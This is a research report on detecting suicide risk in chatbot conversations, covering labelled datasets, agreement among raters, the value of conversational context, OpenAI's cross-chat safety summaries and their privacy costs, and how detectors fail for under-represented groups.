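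An expert who reviewed SR-BERT's errors found two common causes. The model could misclassify general suicidal thoughts when the help-seeker raised many topics or referred only gently to their state of mind. Most of the errors on imminent risk involved short chats that the help-seeker had suddenly left, so the model had fewer messages to use.

### How much context helps, and how early

SuiChat-CN tests the value of context on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues collected messages from 20 public Telegram groups about suicide. Whenever a message contained a term from their list of risk signals, they grouped it with the messages around it, up to a limit of 30 messages or one hour. This produced 13,312 segments from 1,406 users, with an average of 19 messages per segment. Each segment received one of six labels, ranging from irrelevant to a suicide attempt, with a separate category for people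 who encourage suicide or abuse others.

The researchers then kept only the message that contained the signal. All the prompts in this comparison included a few labelled examples, and the scores are macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | F1 with context | F1 with one message |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 69.2 |
| GLM4-Z1-9B | 65.8 | 63.2 |
| GLM4-Z1-9B, fine-tuned | 86.9 | 80.6 |
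| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 84.2 | 74.9 |

Wang and colleagues report mixed results on the value of context, though they conclude that it is essential. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 lost only about three points, and Qwen3-32B improved. After fine-tuning, however, Qwen3-32B scored nine points higher with context than without. Extra messages seem to be most useful to a model trained to interpret them.

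The benchmark probably understates the value of context. Every segment contains at least one message with a recognised signal, and that message alone gives a model a strong clue. The dataset would include the student's conversation only if one of its messages matched the list.

To test how early models can recognise risk, the team gave eight of them only the first part of each of 600 segments. On average, accuracy was 31.3 percentage points higher with the whole segment than with the first 30%, and Qwen3.5-397B went from 58.5% to 92.4%. The models could identify irrelevant conversations almost immediately, with at least 87% accuracy at every stage. But after 30% of the messages, they recognised only between 27% and 52% of suicide attempts, and no model recognised them reliably until it had about 90% of the messages.

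Part of this delay comes from how the researchers built the segments. Each one extends in both directions from the message with the signal, so the first 30% often ends before that message arrives. They also chose segments that models usually labelled correctly with full context, so accuracy on ordinary conversations would probably be lower. The finding is still a good reason to keep checking after the opening messages.

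On Sahar's chats, the improved version of SR-BERT already detected imminent risk fairly well after a fifth of the messages, with an F2 of 39, although this again depends on 23 cases. People contact a crisis service because they are in distress, so they may state the problem sooner than chatbot users do. According to *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), chatbot users often begin with everyday tasks and disclose sensitive concerns only after they come to trust the product. Designers of a chatbot's detection layer should therefore expect late disclosures.

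### Safeguards that weaken in long chats

A longer conversation gives a detector more evidence, but it can also make the chatbot's own behaviour less reliable. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later.

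OpenAI also admitted that its systems had missed some content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing." It was adjusting the thresholds. Such misses are especially serious in a long chat, when the product depends most on its filters.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) provides some independent evidence of this deterioration. In its simulated conversations, concerning chatbot behaviour increased with the number of turns. The rise was steeper for simulated users with mania or psychosis than for those with depression. But some conversations showed almost no escalation, and in others the risk rose and then fell.

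### Notes about earlier risk

Even a model that handles long conversations well can't respond to what a user wrote in another chat unless the product makes that information available to it. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was researching how to do this, so that ChatGPT could still respond appropriately if someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later started another.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced the resulting feature, called safety summaries, in May. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about earlier messages that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. If a later request raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT can use any relevant notes when it answers. In the student's case, a note about the wish not to wake up, expressed on Monday, could lead ChatGPT to ask about it on Tuesday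 before helping to find the cat a home.

Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when the system should create a note, how much earlier context to consider and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. OpenAI says the notes are narrow in scope, last for a limited time and are separate from ChatGPT's general memory. It also trained ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully, both within a conversation and across several.

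OpenAI tested the updates on difficult conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. For suicide and self-harm, safe-response performance improved by 50% in long single conversations. Across separate conversations, it improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time.

These figures show improvement, but OpenAI didn't publish the rates before or after it. A 50% relative improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% of replies being safe, or from 60% to 90%. It does set an upper limit on the starting point, because the final rate can't exceed 100%:

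starting rate ≤ 100% / 1.5 ≈ 67%

If OpenAI means a relative rise in the share of safe replies, then before the update at least a third of the replies in the long-conversation test were not the safe ones OpenAI intended. The same calculation for the 39% improvement gives at least 28%. OpenAI chose these cases because they were hard, so the failure rate in everyday use could be much lower.

OpenAI also didn't report the number of test conversations or the false alarm rate. In ordinary chats, it found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without safety summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't reduce general quality, but it doesn't measure how often the system treats a harmless request as dangerous. An average over everyday chats could easily hide a problem that affects only people with a note about past distress.

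The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower factuality score matters because an error in a note can affect more than one reply. *FTA-Mem* (2026), a paper on memory in long-term dialogue, warns that incorrect or outdated memories can persist across sessions, and that inferred emotional states are particularly ambiguous. If the student is simply moving abroad, a note that they are "giving away possessions after a failure" would be accurate but misleading, and could make their next few harmless requests look suspicious too.

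A correct note doesn't guarantee a helpful answer either. Min and colleagues used chats donated by 22 people to simulate 14,256 long-term histories in which a user talked to an assistant with memory over 60 sessions. In the crisis simulations, the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety halfway through. Afterwards, the assistant often gave advice before the user was ready for it and frequently left out follow-up and planning for next steps. The experiment used one assistant model and didn't test OpenAI's summaries.

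### The privacy cost of remembering

Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people expect privacy when they disclose suicidal thoughts, while effective prevention often requires someone to share that information. Carrying information about risk from one chat to the next creates a similar conflict within a single product, because someone may open a new chat to leave the last conversation behind.

Memory can also reveal things a person never stated. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) gives the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A public directory links the code to a counselling programme, so an assistant could combine the three facts and infer that the user is going to counselling. The researchers found such inferences in all six memory systems they tested. A safety summary is meant to connect facts from separate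 chats, so designers can't remove this risk entirely without losing the benefit.

OpenAI limits the context it keeps and when ChatGPT uses it, but users can't opt out. Its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* states that turning off memory or personalisation doesn't disable "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations." According to *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the same exception applies to temporary chats, which don't appear in a user's history or create memories. OpenAI may keep copies for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

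A reasonable argument for this exception is that if switching off memory also switched off the safety notes, someone could hide a crisis by changing one setting. But the exception disadvantages everyone else who has ever written about distress, including people who have recovered and people whom the system misunderstood. Some may decide not to mention suicidal thoughts at all, which would leave the detection layer with less information.

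A short time limit would reduce that problem, since the notes would expire as the crisis receded. OpenAI has said such a limit exists, but its May 2026 announcement doesn't give the length. Users can review and correct ChatGPT's ordinary memory, but neither help page mentions a way to do this for a safety summary. A student who gave their cat to a friend because they were moving abroad would have no obvious way to find out that a note existed or to correct it.

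## Where labelled examples come from and who labels them

SR-BERT learned from Sahar chats that volunteers had already labelled for suicide risk. Other trained classifiers also need labelled examples, as does anyone testing a prompted model. But the conversations that would make the best examples are also the ones people most want to keep private, so developers often use data that is easier to obtain.

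To train a classifier on the student's first message, "I'm so tired. I just want it all to stop," someone would have to find it among millions of others and decide whether to ask the student's permission. Several people would then label it using a rubric (written criteria for each label), probably disagree, and settle on one label, which would serve as the correct answer during training.

### How a Reddit user gets a risk label

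One of the most widely used collections is the UMD corpus from the University of Maryland, also called CLPsych after the workshop that ran a competition on it. Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018) describe how they built it in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*. They started with a snapshot of public Reddit posts up to August 2015 and found 11,129 people who had posted on r/SuicideWatch and had at least ten posts across Reddit. The university's ethics board treated the work as research on existing, anonymous data, so the team didn't need the writers' consent. The team replaced usernames with numbers.

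The rubric had four levels: no risk, low, moderate and severe. "Severe" meant the reader believed the person was at high risk of attempting suicide in the near future. Readers had detailed instructions to look for evidence in the person's thoughts, feelings, practical preparations and circumstances, such as isolation or an earlier attempt.

Four specialists in suicide risk independently rated 245 users. Their agreement averaged 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two who had detailed instructions agreed more closely (0.84) than the two who relied on their training (0.77). The researchers combined the four ratings into one label per user with a statistical model that estimates each rater's reliability.

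Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, rated 865 users, including the same 245. Their agreement was only 0.55, and they tended to overestimate risk. Of the 50 users the specialists considered low-risk, the crowdworkers rated 26 as moderate or severe. They also rated 51 of the 115 moderate-risk users as severe. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to overestimate risk too, which Shing and colleagues consider better than underestimating it when a person will review each flag.

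Crowdworkers are much cheaper, though. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) puts the cost of assessing one user in this corpus at $0.09 for a non-expert and an estimated $5.35 for an expert. At those prices, rating each of the 11,129 users once would cost about $1,000 with crowdworkers and $60,000 with experts.

#### A label for a person, applied to a post

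The UMD label describes a user, based on everything they posted on r/SuicideWatch. Raters could never lower it, so if someone wrote that they were going to kill themselves and later that they had decided against it, the severe rating stood.

That is a cautious way to judge a person, but it causes problems when a developer needs to label single messages. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of Suicide Ideation Detection using Deep Learning* (2022) reports that every post by a severe-risk user carries the severe label. The post about deciding against suicide would teach a classifier that such a statement indicates severe risk. More than half of the posts in that version of the data were labelled severe. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) avoids the problem by joining each user's posts into one document. But a model trained this way learns to assess a posting history, which a chatbot doesn't have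 when a new user types two sentences.

Another common dataset, Reddit C-SSRS, also has one label per user rather than per post. Its project page, *Suicide Risk Assessment using Reddit*, offers anonymised posts and expert labels for 500 users. According to Krishnan and colleagues, four psychiatrists sorted these users into five categories, including one for people who were only supporting others. Krishnan and colleagues labelled their own 516 posts one at a time, partly because a moderation API also scores one message at a time.

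Rubrics also differ in whether they count evidence of safety. *The methodology of Constructing the Large-Scale Dataset for Detecting Presuicidal and Anti-Suicidal* (2026), a project on Russian social media, has annotators look for signs that suicide is less likely as well as signs of danger. Under that rubric, a decision not to go through with suicide would count as evidence of safety.

### When the forum supplies the label

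A developer can avoid paying raters by labelling posts by forum, counting everything from r/SuicideWatch as risk and everything from an unrelated forum as safe. In the UMD corpus, the specialists saw no evidence of risk in 36 of the 245 r/SuicideWatch users they rated, so by their judgment the forum label would have been wrong for about one in seven of those users.

The choice of safe examples can do more damage. In *Self-Harm Detection for Mental Health Chatbots* (2021), Deshpande and Warren built a classifier that they hoped to add to a youth chatbot called HeadStrong. They took examples of risk from r/SuicideWatch and safe examples from two forums about video games and one about football. A classifier can separate these almost perfectly by learning which posts are about games, without learning anything about suicide. Such a classifier would probably flag the student's message, which is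 unhappy and mentions neither games nor football.

The researchers suspected something like this and tested their first models on posts from a forum about domestic violence, where people write about fear and distress but seldom about harming themselves. Only two posts in this test set indicated a risk of self-harm. The better model was right about 86% of the posts, but a program that flagged nothing would have made only two mistakes. Nearly all of the model's errors must have been false alarms.

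Deshpande and Warren then added domestic violence posts to the training data and switched to a stronger language model, which reached 92% accuracy. But the new test set mixed posts from all five forums, so the easy gaming and football posts could have hidden the fact that the model still made errors on the hard ones. The final model scored 97% on 12,442 newer Reddit posts. The researchers could not explain the improvement and acknowledged that nobody knew how the model would perform on real chatbot users.

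Shing and colleagues tried a task that removes much of the shortcut. They collected people's posts elsewhere on Reddit from the days before their first r/SuicideWatch post, leaving out all mental-health forums, and compared them with posts by people who had never used such forums. The best classifier had an F1 of about 0.66 on a test set split almost evenly between the two groups. The method is old, and some of the future r/SuicideWatch users may not have been suicidal yet, but the drop suggests that the problem is much easier when the examples of risk all come from a forum about suicide.

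### Crisis chats and counselling messages

Crisis services have conversations in which people explain their distress to somebody who answers. These are closer than social media posts to what a chatbot receives, but researchers rarely get to use them. In *Applications of Large Language Models in the Field of Suicide Prevention*, Holmes, Tang and colleagues reviewed 43 studies found in searches up to February 2024. Of these, 31 used data from social media and three used data from crisis counselling.

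Thomas, Lucht and colleagues built the dataset for *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction in Youth Crisis* from sessions on krisenchat, a German text line for people up to the age of 25. They selected 1,348 of 14,073 sessions. Three raters trained on 50 practice conversations, rated the sessions independently using the C-SSRS, and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They used three categories: no suicidality, suicidal ideation (levels 1 and 2 of the scale), and "advanced suicidal engagement," which ranges from considering a method to attempting suicide.

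The classifier reached an AUC (the probability that a random case outscores a random non-case) of 0.89. Because there were three categories, the researchers compared each with the other two and averaged the results:

AUC = (0.96 + 0.85 + 0.87) / 3 ≈ 0.89

The highest figure is for sessions without suicidality, which the classifier rarely confused with other sessions. It was less reliable at judging severity and put only 72% of advanced sessions in the correct category.

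The team's choice of sessions probably made the first distinction easier. They replaced any control session that contained suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm, and excluded sessions that were too short to assess or had ended early. SR-BERT made most of its errors on imminent risk in abandoned chats like these. The team also duplicated sessions from the rarer categories until all three categories were the same size, even in the test set. An AUC of 0.89 is therefore weak evidence of how many of a helpline's alerts would be correct, and weaker evidence for a general chatbot's.

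Some services get their labels from the person who took the chat. For the *SAGE* (2026) data, volunteers at a crisis service talked to each help-seeker for about 40 minutes and then recorded the problems they had identified, choosing from 29 categories. A volunteer can ask what a help-seeker means by "it all" before choosing a label, but someone reading the transcript later cannot. However, the label depends on one person's judgment at the end of a difficult conversation.

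#### Thousands of short messages

*PsyGUARD* (Qiu, Ma and Lan, 2024), a Chinese project on text counselling, has far more labelled examples (14,800) because each one is a single short text, 30 characters long on average. Only 3,000 came from real conversations between counsellors and clients. Another 4,000 came from real conversations with a machine, 4,000 from a published dialogue collection called SmileChat, and 3,800 from social media.

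Three final-year psychology students labelled every text, choosing from 11 categories. At first they agreed only moderately, with kappas between 0.51 and 0.57, so the researchers discussed the disputed cases with them and revised the categories. In the next five batches, kappa rose to between 0.74 and 0.82, and it stayed above 0.7 for the rest of the work. The majority decided each label, and the students discussed any text that all three had labelled differently. They earned about 1.5 yuan per text.

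Even a dataset of this size has few examples of the most urgent situations. It contains 118 labels for suicide attempts and 22 for preparations. The researchers reserved a tenth of the data for testing, so the test set has about two examples of preparation, too few to measure how well a classifier detects it.

The labels did improve the classifiers. Krishnan and colleagues found that a good prompt beat training on a few hundred posts, but PsyGUARD had nearly 12,000 training examples. Models trained on them scored 65 to 72 out of 100 on macro F1, while no prompted model, including GPT-4, scored above 52. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. Qiu and colleagues also tested their system on 1,000 random messages from a counselling app and found it 95.2% accurate. They didn't report how many of those messages were suicidal, and if fewer than 48 were, a program that never flagged a message would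 have been more accurate.

### Conversations with chatbots

Real chatbot conversations most closely match the traffic a chatbot's classifier has to screen. To collect some for *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 15 people aged 13 to 21, with a parent's consent for those under 18, and helped each of them export their chat history during a video call. The participants chose which parts to share, and together they provided 344 conversations from ChatGPT, Character.ai and other services.

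The researchers divided the conversations into 3,999 short exchanges and labelled 918 of them unsafe. That label covered 91 types of harm, including sexual content and loss of privacy, so 918 is not a count of exchanges showing suicide risk. The real conversations came from only 15 participants and contained 66 of the 91 types, so the team used synthetic data to cover the other 25.

Letting participants choose what to share is right, but it may exclude the most useful examples. A teenager who had told a chatbot about wanting to die might well choose not to share that conversation with researchers.

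A feedback button could collect more conversations at lower cost, if users agreed to share a chat when they rated it. These conversations would be unusual too, since people in crisis have little reason to stop and rate an answer. Users would also be rating the reply rather than their own risk, so a thumbs-down might mean either that the chatbot missed a serious disclosure or that it offered the tired student a suicide hotline.

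| Source | Labelled examples | What one label describes | What is missing for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMD corpus (Shing and colleagues) | 245 users rated by specialists, 865 by crowdworkers | A user's posts on r/SuicideWatch | Risk in single messages |
| Reddit C-SSRS (*Suicide Risk Assessment using Reddit*) | 500 users | A user's posts | Risk in single messages |
| German helpline (Thomas and colleagues) | 1,348 sessions | A counselling session | Everyday use, children under 14, very short chats |
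| PsyGUARD (Qiu and colleagues) | 14,800 texts | One short text | The surrounding conversation |
| YouthSafe logs (Yu and colleagues) | 3,999 exchanges from 15 people | One exchange | Whatever participants kept private |

### Finding rare cases in ordinary traffic

A company that runs a chatbot has many conversations to label, but almost none of them involve self-harm. People labelling random messages would spend nearly all their time on unrelated ones, such as requests for recipes or homework help. Active learning reduces this waste by using the current classifier to choose which messages people label next.

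Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI used this method for an early version of its moderation API. They had trouble finding public examples of self-harm, so they began with synthetic ones. They then repeated a cycle:

1. Take a large random sample of real traffic, mask personal information and score each text with the latest classifier.
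2. Select some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. Have people label the selected texts, add them to the training data and train the classifier again.

In one experiment, researchers scored 500,000 texts in each round and selected about 2,000 for labelling. Self-harm made up 0.09% of the texts chosen at random, or about two in a batch of 2,000, and 1.85% of those chosen by active learning, or 37 in a batch.

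Labelled examples from real traffic improved one classifier far more than synthetic examples did. When trained on about 90,000 public texts, the classifier had an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic texts raised this to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic raised it to 0.621.

Active learning can still miss risky messages, because it selects texts that the classifier already scores as risky or uncertain. If the classifier confidently scored the student's message as harmless, a human would read it only if it were picked at random from hundreds of thousands. The random share is therefore worth keeping, even though most of it is irrelevant.

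The definition of self-harm also limited what this system could learn. Labellers looked for text that graphically described or supported self-harm, so more active learning would have added more examples of harmful text, but not necessarily of people at risk.

Companies have made much less public about how they label conversations now. In its October 2025 post, OpenAI says it uses data from real conversations and detailed guides, which outside mental-health experts review. It also says clinicians write ideal replies and rate the safety of the model's answers. It doesn't say who labels users' messages for risk, how many they label or whether it still uses active learning to select them.

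### How closely raters agree

If two qualified people disagree about a message, a classifier can't agree with both. Studies measure this disagreement in different ways, so comparing their figures takes some care.

| What the raters judged | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A Reddit user's suicide risk (Shing and colleagues) | Four specialists | Alpha 0.81 |
| A Reddit user's suicide risk (Shing and colleagues) | Crowdworkers | Alpha 0.55 |
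| The severity of a Reddit post (Krishnan and colleagues) | Three psychiatrists, 20 posts | Weighted kappa 0.94–0.96 |
| The category of a short text (Qiu and colleagues) | Three psychology students | Kappa 0.51–0.57 at first, later above 0.7 |
| Whether a chatbot's reply was desirable (OpenAI) | Psychiatrists and psychologists | 71–77% of judgments matched |

The psychiatrists' scores look almost perfect partly because weighted kappa gives substantial credit for ratings that are close but not identical. Each pair of psychiatrists disagreed on two or three of the 20 posts, always by one level, so they agreed exactly on 85% or 90% of the posts. With so few posts, one more disagreement would have lowered a pair's exact agreement by five percentage points.

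OpenAI's figure is a plain percentage, which includes agreement by luck. Kappa removes it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the clinicians judged half of the replies undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 71–77% agreement would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they judged only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair" but didn't publish the share of replies judged undesirable, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual kappa.

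The clinicians were also answering a different question from the other raters. Two of them could agree that the student might be suicidal but disagree about whether the chatbot should first ask a question or give a hotline number. The 71–77% figure therefore can't be used as an upper limit on how accurately a detector can recognise risk. It is more relevant to automated graders of chatbot replies, because clinicians often disagree about the right score.

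A company can raise agreement among labellers by improving its instructions. Markov and colleagues held regular meetings about borderline cases and added examples to the rubric. They found that auditing random labels was nearly useless, because a labeller who marked everything as safe would almost always be right. So for each category, they checked ten texts that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier rated as likely to be undesired. To find other mistakes, they trained classifiers on separate halves of the data, used each one to score the half it hadn't been trained on, and looked at where the scores contradicted the labels.

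### A clinician's reading and what happened later

High agreement shows that raters apply a rubric in the same way, but they could all be wrong about the person who wrote the post. Shing and colleagues had no health records, questionnaires or later outcomes for the Reddit users, so they could not check whether the people rated as severe were more likely to attempt suicide. Similarly, if three psychiatrists labelled the student's message as passive ideation when the student only wanted the exams to end, the dataset would record ideation, and a classifier that correctly recognised exam stress would be marked wrong.

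Shing and colleagues defend clinicians' labels by arguing that psychiatric diagnosis also relies largely on clinicians recognising patterns. A classifier that reproduced a specialist's judgment would be useful where there is no specialist. That is a good reason to use it to decide who should get a supportive question or a helpline number, but not to treat its score as a forecast.

Researchers can also assess risk by asking the people who wrote the posts. In *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual Facebook posts*, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues combined 83,292 posts by 1,002 Facebook users with clinically valid psychosocial information about the same people. This provides a check on risk that doesn't depend on a stranger's interpretation of the posts, though it doesn't record what those people did later.

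### Consent and restricted access

Only one of the 31 social media studies in the review by Holmes and colleagues asked people for permission to use their data, and that study used images rather than text. Researchers usually reason that they don't need permission because the posts are already public. The people who wrote the posts may have expected other distressed users to read them without imagining that a company would train a detector on them.

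The helpline study relied on krisenchat's terms of service, which state that the service may use data for research without directly identifying anyone. Someone in a crisis is unlikely to read such terms carefully. The researchers excluded anyone under 14 or of unknown age because of concerns about consent, so the training data left out the helpline's youngest users.

Asking each person directly is more respectful but yields less data. Shing and colleagues cite a study in which nearly 40% of 5,256 social media users approached in an emergency department agreed to share both their posts and their health records. That is a high rate for such a personal request, but the people who refused may differ from those who agreed.

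The labellers need protection too, because they may read about suicide for weeks. In the Russian project, they take a well-being test before and after every block of work, and a depression questionnaire at the start and end. Qiu and colleagues had counsellors interview the students after each small batch, and Wang and colleagues arranged similar conversations for the people who labelled the Chinese group chats. These precautions add to the cost of a large dataset.

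Dataset owners restrict who can use their data. Applicants for the University of Maryland's *UMD Reddit Suicidality Dataset* must prove that an ethics board has reviewed their project, and a supervisor's approval isn't enough. Three members of a governance committee then consider the request. To use PsyGUARD, academic researchers must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and companies need a licence. OpenAI didn't release the test set from its own traffic, citing privacy and legal reasons.

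These restrictions protect people who never agreed to have their data used, but they also encourage researchers to keep reusing the data they can get. *Beyond Accuracy*, published in June 2026, still trained its models on the UMD corpus, whose posts were written no later than 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Simulated conversations avoid the problem because they expose nobody's private life. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to simulated users, could publish all of its conversations along with the clinicians' ratings.

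## What a detector gets wrong when its examples do not represent its users

A classifier trained on Reddit posts from 2015 may work less well on today's chatbot conversations because many users write about distress differently. Distribution shift, the difference between the texts a model was trained on and those it classifies in use, can greatly worsen its performance. For example, Markov and colleagues' early moderation classifier detected self-harm poorly in OpenAI's traffic until they added labelled examples from that traffic.

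That mismatch affected every user, but sometimes the examples suit most users and leave out one group, such as teenagers or people who write in Portuguese. The detector can then look accurate overall while it misses many of that group's genuine cases or flags its members' jokes as signs of risk.

### How a mismatch turns into errors

Some errors come from language missing from the training examples. Suppose a younger student feels the same as the one who wrote "I just want it all to stop," but uses an expression found only at her school. If the examples contained nothing like it, the classifier has little evidence of risk. Most messages without such evidence are harmless, so the classifier will usually give hers a low score, and the product will miss the case.

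Leaving harmless uses of a word out of the examples causes false alarms instead. In some American schools, "suicides" are a running drill, and Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Casual From Critical*, found teenagers complaining about them in a group chat. A classifier trained on the word only as it appears in suicide forums would probably flag those messages.

A classifier can also learn an association that holds only in its training data. Deshpande and Warren's safe examples came mostly from gaming and football forums, so their classifier could treat talk of games as a sign of safety. Qadir and colleagues may have found a similar pattern. Words about space and place helped one of their models recognise exaggeration, as in the chat about the running drill, which mentioned hills, hot ground and the track. A runner who mentioned the track while writing about wanting to die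 could therefore get a lower risk score, even though being near a track doesn't make anyone less likely to be suicidal.

More data from the same source doesn't correct these mistakes, because the same word can carry a different probability of risk in different places:

P(risk | "suicides" in a suicide forum) ≠ P(risk | "suicides" in a track team's chat)

Another 100,000 forum posts would make the estimate on the left more precise but provide no information about the one on the right. Estimating that one requires messages from track teams.

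### How an average hides the gap

Suppose 90% of a chatbot's users belong to group A and 10% to group B, and that genuine risk is equally common in both. The detector's sensitivity is 95% for group A, whose language fills the training data, and 60% for group B. Overall sensitivity is the average of the two, weighted by each group's share of the genuine cases:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

A company that published only this figure would appear to have a good detector. The counts for 1,000 genuine cases look different:

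| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 855 | 60 | 915 |
| Missed | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |

Group B has a tenth of the cases but almost half of the misses. Someone at risk in group B is eight times as likely to go unnoticed as someone at risk in group A. If the detector missed every case in group B, overall sensitivity would still be 85.5%.

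The same weighting affects what developers choose to improve. Raising sensitivity for group A from 95% to 97% would find 18 more people per 1,000 cases. To find as many more in group B, developers would have to raise sensitivity from 60% to 78%. A team judged on the overall figure therefore has little reason to work on the smaller group, and a training procedure that minimises total errors gives that group little weight.

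If risk were twice as common in group B, its members would make up 18% of the cases and overall sensitivity would fall to 88.6%. The average would then reflect slightly more of the problem, but a reader still couldn't tell from it which users the detector was missing.

Reporting results separately solves this only if the test set contains enough cases from each group. A test set with 100 genuine cases would have about ten from group B. If the detector caught six of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in group B would run from about 31% to 83%, so the detector could be terrible or fairly good. With 100 cases from group B and the same 60% result, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 69%.

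### Young people's slang

Teenagers often use the vocabulary of suicide without meaning it, which makes serious uses harder to recognise. Qadir and colleagues studied this in private Instagram messages donated by 151 people aged 13 to 21. They sorted 2,019 conversation segments into personal disclosures, discussion of somebody else's experience, and hyperbole such as "This homework is killing me!"

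The best model, a small relative of BERT, separated messages about self-harm or suicide from other messages with 99% accuracy. Removing keywords associated with the topic lowered accuracy to 88%. The error rate therefore rose from 1% to 12%, so the model had relied heavily on explicit vocabulary, although the paper describes the performance as holding up.

Telling the three kinds of message apart was harder. The researchers tested the model on single messages and then on segments of 15 to 20 messages.

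| What the young person was doing | Recall, one message | Recall, with context |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating or joking | 97% | 94% |
| Discussing somebody else | 78% | 95% |
| Disclosing their own risk | 73% | 79% |

The model performed worst on disclosures, the most important category. Context helped it find more of them, although precision for that category fell from 86% to 83%. Of the 83 errors the researchers list, 39 were disclosures the model treated as hyperbole, while only 15 were hyperbole it treated as disclosure. A product designed to ignore jokes may therefore miss some real disclosures from this age group.

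Some of the benefit of context came from friends' reactions. In one chat, the model treated a statement about suicide as exaggeration until it processed the friend's alarmed reply. In another, laughter showed that an apparent injury was a joke. Chatbot conversations don't include friends, so the same model might benefit less from context there.

Qadir and colleagues trained and tested their models on the same young people's messages, so the study shows that the task is difficult even with suitable examples, but not how much worse a detector trained on adults would do. The participants were also unusual, since 71% were female and the original project recruited only people who had had at least two private conversations that made them or someone else feel unsafe. The paper also gives conflicting counts of personal disclosures, 1,262 segments in the text and 498 in a table, so it isn't clear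 which category was most common.

### Languages other than English

Most of the datasets and tests described so far are in English. Krishnan and colleagues tested only English text, and *Beyond Accuracy* used the English posts of the UMD corpus. Other detectors were built from Hebrew, German and Chinese conversations, each with locally labelled data. *The First Multilingual Model For The Detection of Suicide Texts* appeared in December 2024, which suggests that researchers only recently began trying to cover several languages with one detector.

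Some developers disclose the limits of their training data. The documentation for *MindGuard 4B*, a risk classifier from the health company Sword Health, warns that the model was trained and validated only on English conversations and that the data may not represent the ways all cultures express distress. It also advises against using the model on single messages or very short chats, because its training conversations were longer.

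A multilingual language model gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings in different languages, so a classifier trained on English examples may partly work in Spanish. It is unclear how much of what it learned depends on English. In the German helpline data, Thomas and colleagues found that self-reference, negation, absolutist words and expressions of low self-esteem helped to predict suicidality. English and German speakers normally have to say "I" or "ich" when talking about themselves. Spanish and Japanese speakers often leave the pronoun out, so a classifier that relied on first-person pronouns would have fewer of them to use as evidence.

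Translating every message into English first would avoid the need for new training data, but a literal translation can make an idiom about death alarming or meaningless, and the classifier can't recover the lost meaning. None of these studies measured how many cases an English-trained detector misses in another language. A company therefore can't assume that its English results apply to other languages, or reliably estimate how much worse the detector would perform.

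### Race in medical and death records

The evidence on race comes from other kinds of data, mainly models that predict suicide from health records. These models use diagnoses, prescriptions and past visits, so their error rates can't be applied to a chatbot. They are still useful because researchers have compared their errors across groups and looked for the causes.

Coley, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide*, examined models that estimate a patient's suicide risk after a mental-health visit. They concluded that the models may bring fewer benefits and more potential harms to Black patients, American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and patients with no recorded race or ethnicity than to White, Hispanic and Asian patients.

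According to the researchers, as reported in Psychiatric News (2021), one possible cause is that health records may be less accurate for patients who have had trouble getting treatment. Coley gave another explanation in a statement from the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2021), saying that current methods maximise performance across the entire population, so accuracy for the largest subgroup, White patients, outweighs accuracy for smaller ones. A chatbot doesn't depend on medical records, but its developers can easily make the same mistake of maximising overall performance, as in the example of groups A and B.

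Some groups are almost absent from the data. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* looked at two existing models. The validation sample for one had no reported American Indian or Alaska Native patients. In the sample for the other, they accounted for 37,717 of about 3.4 million visits, or 1.1%.

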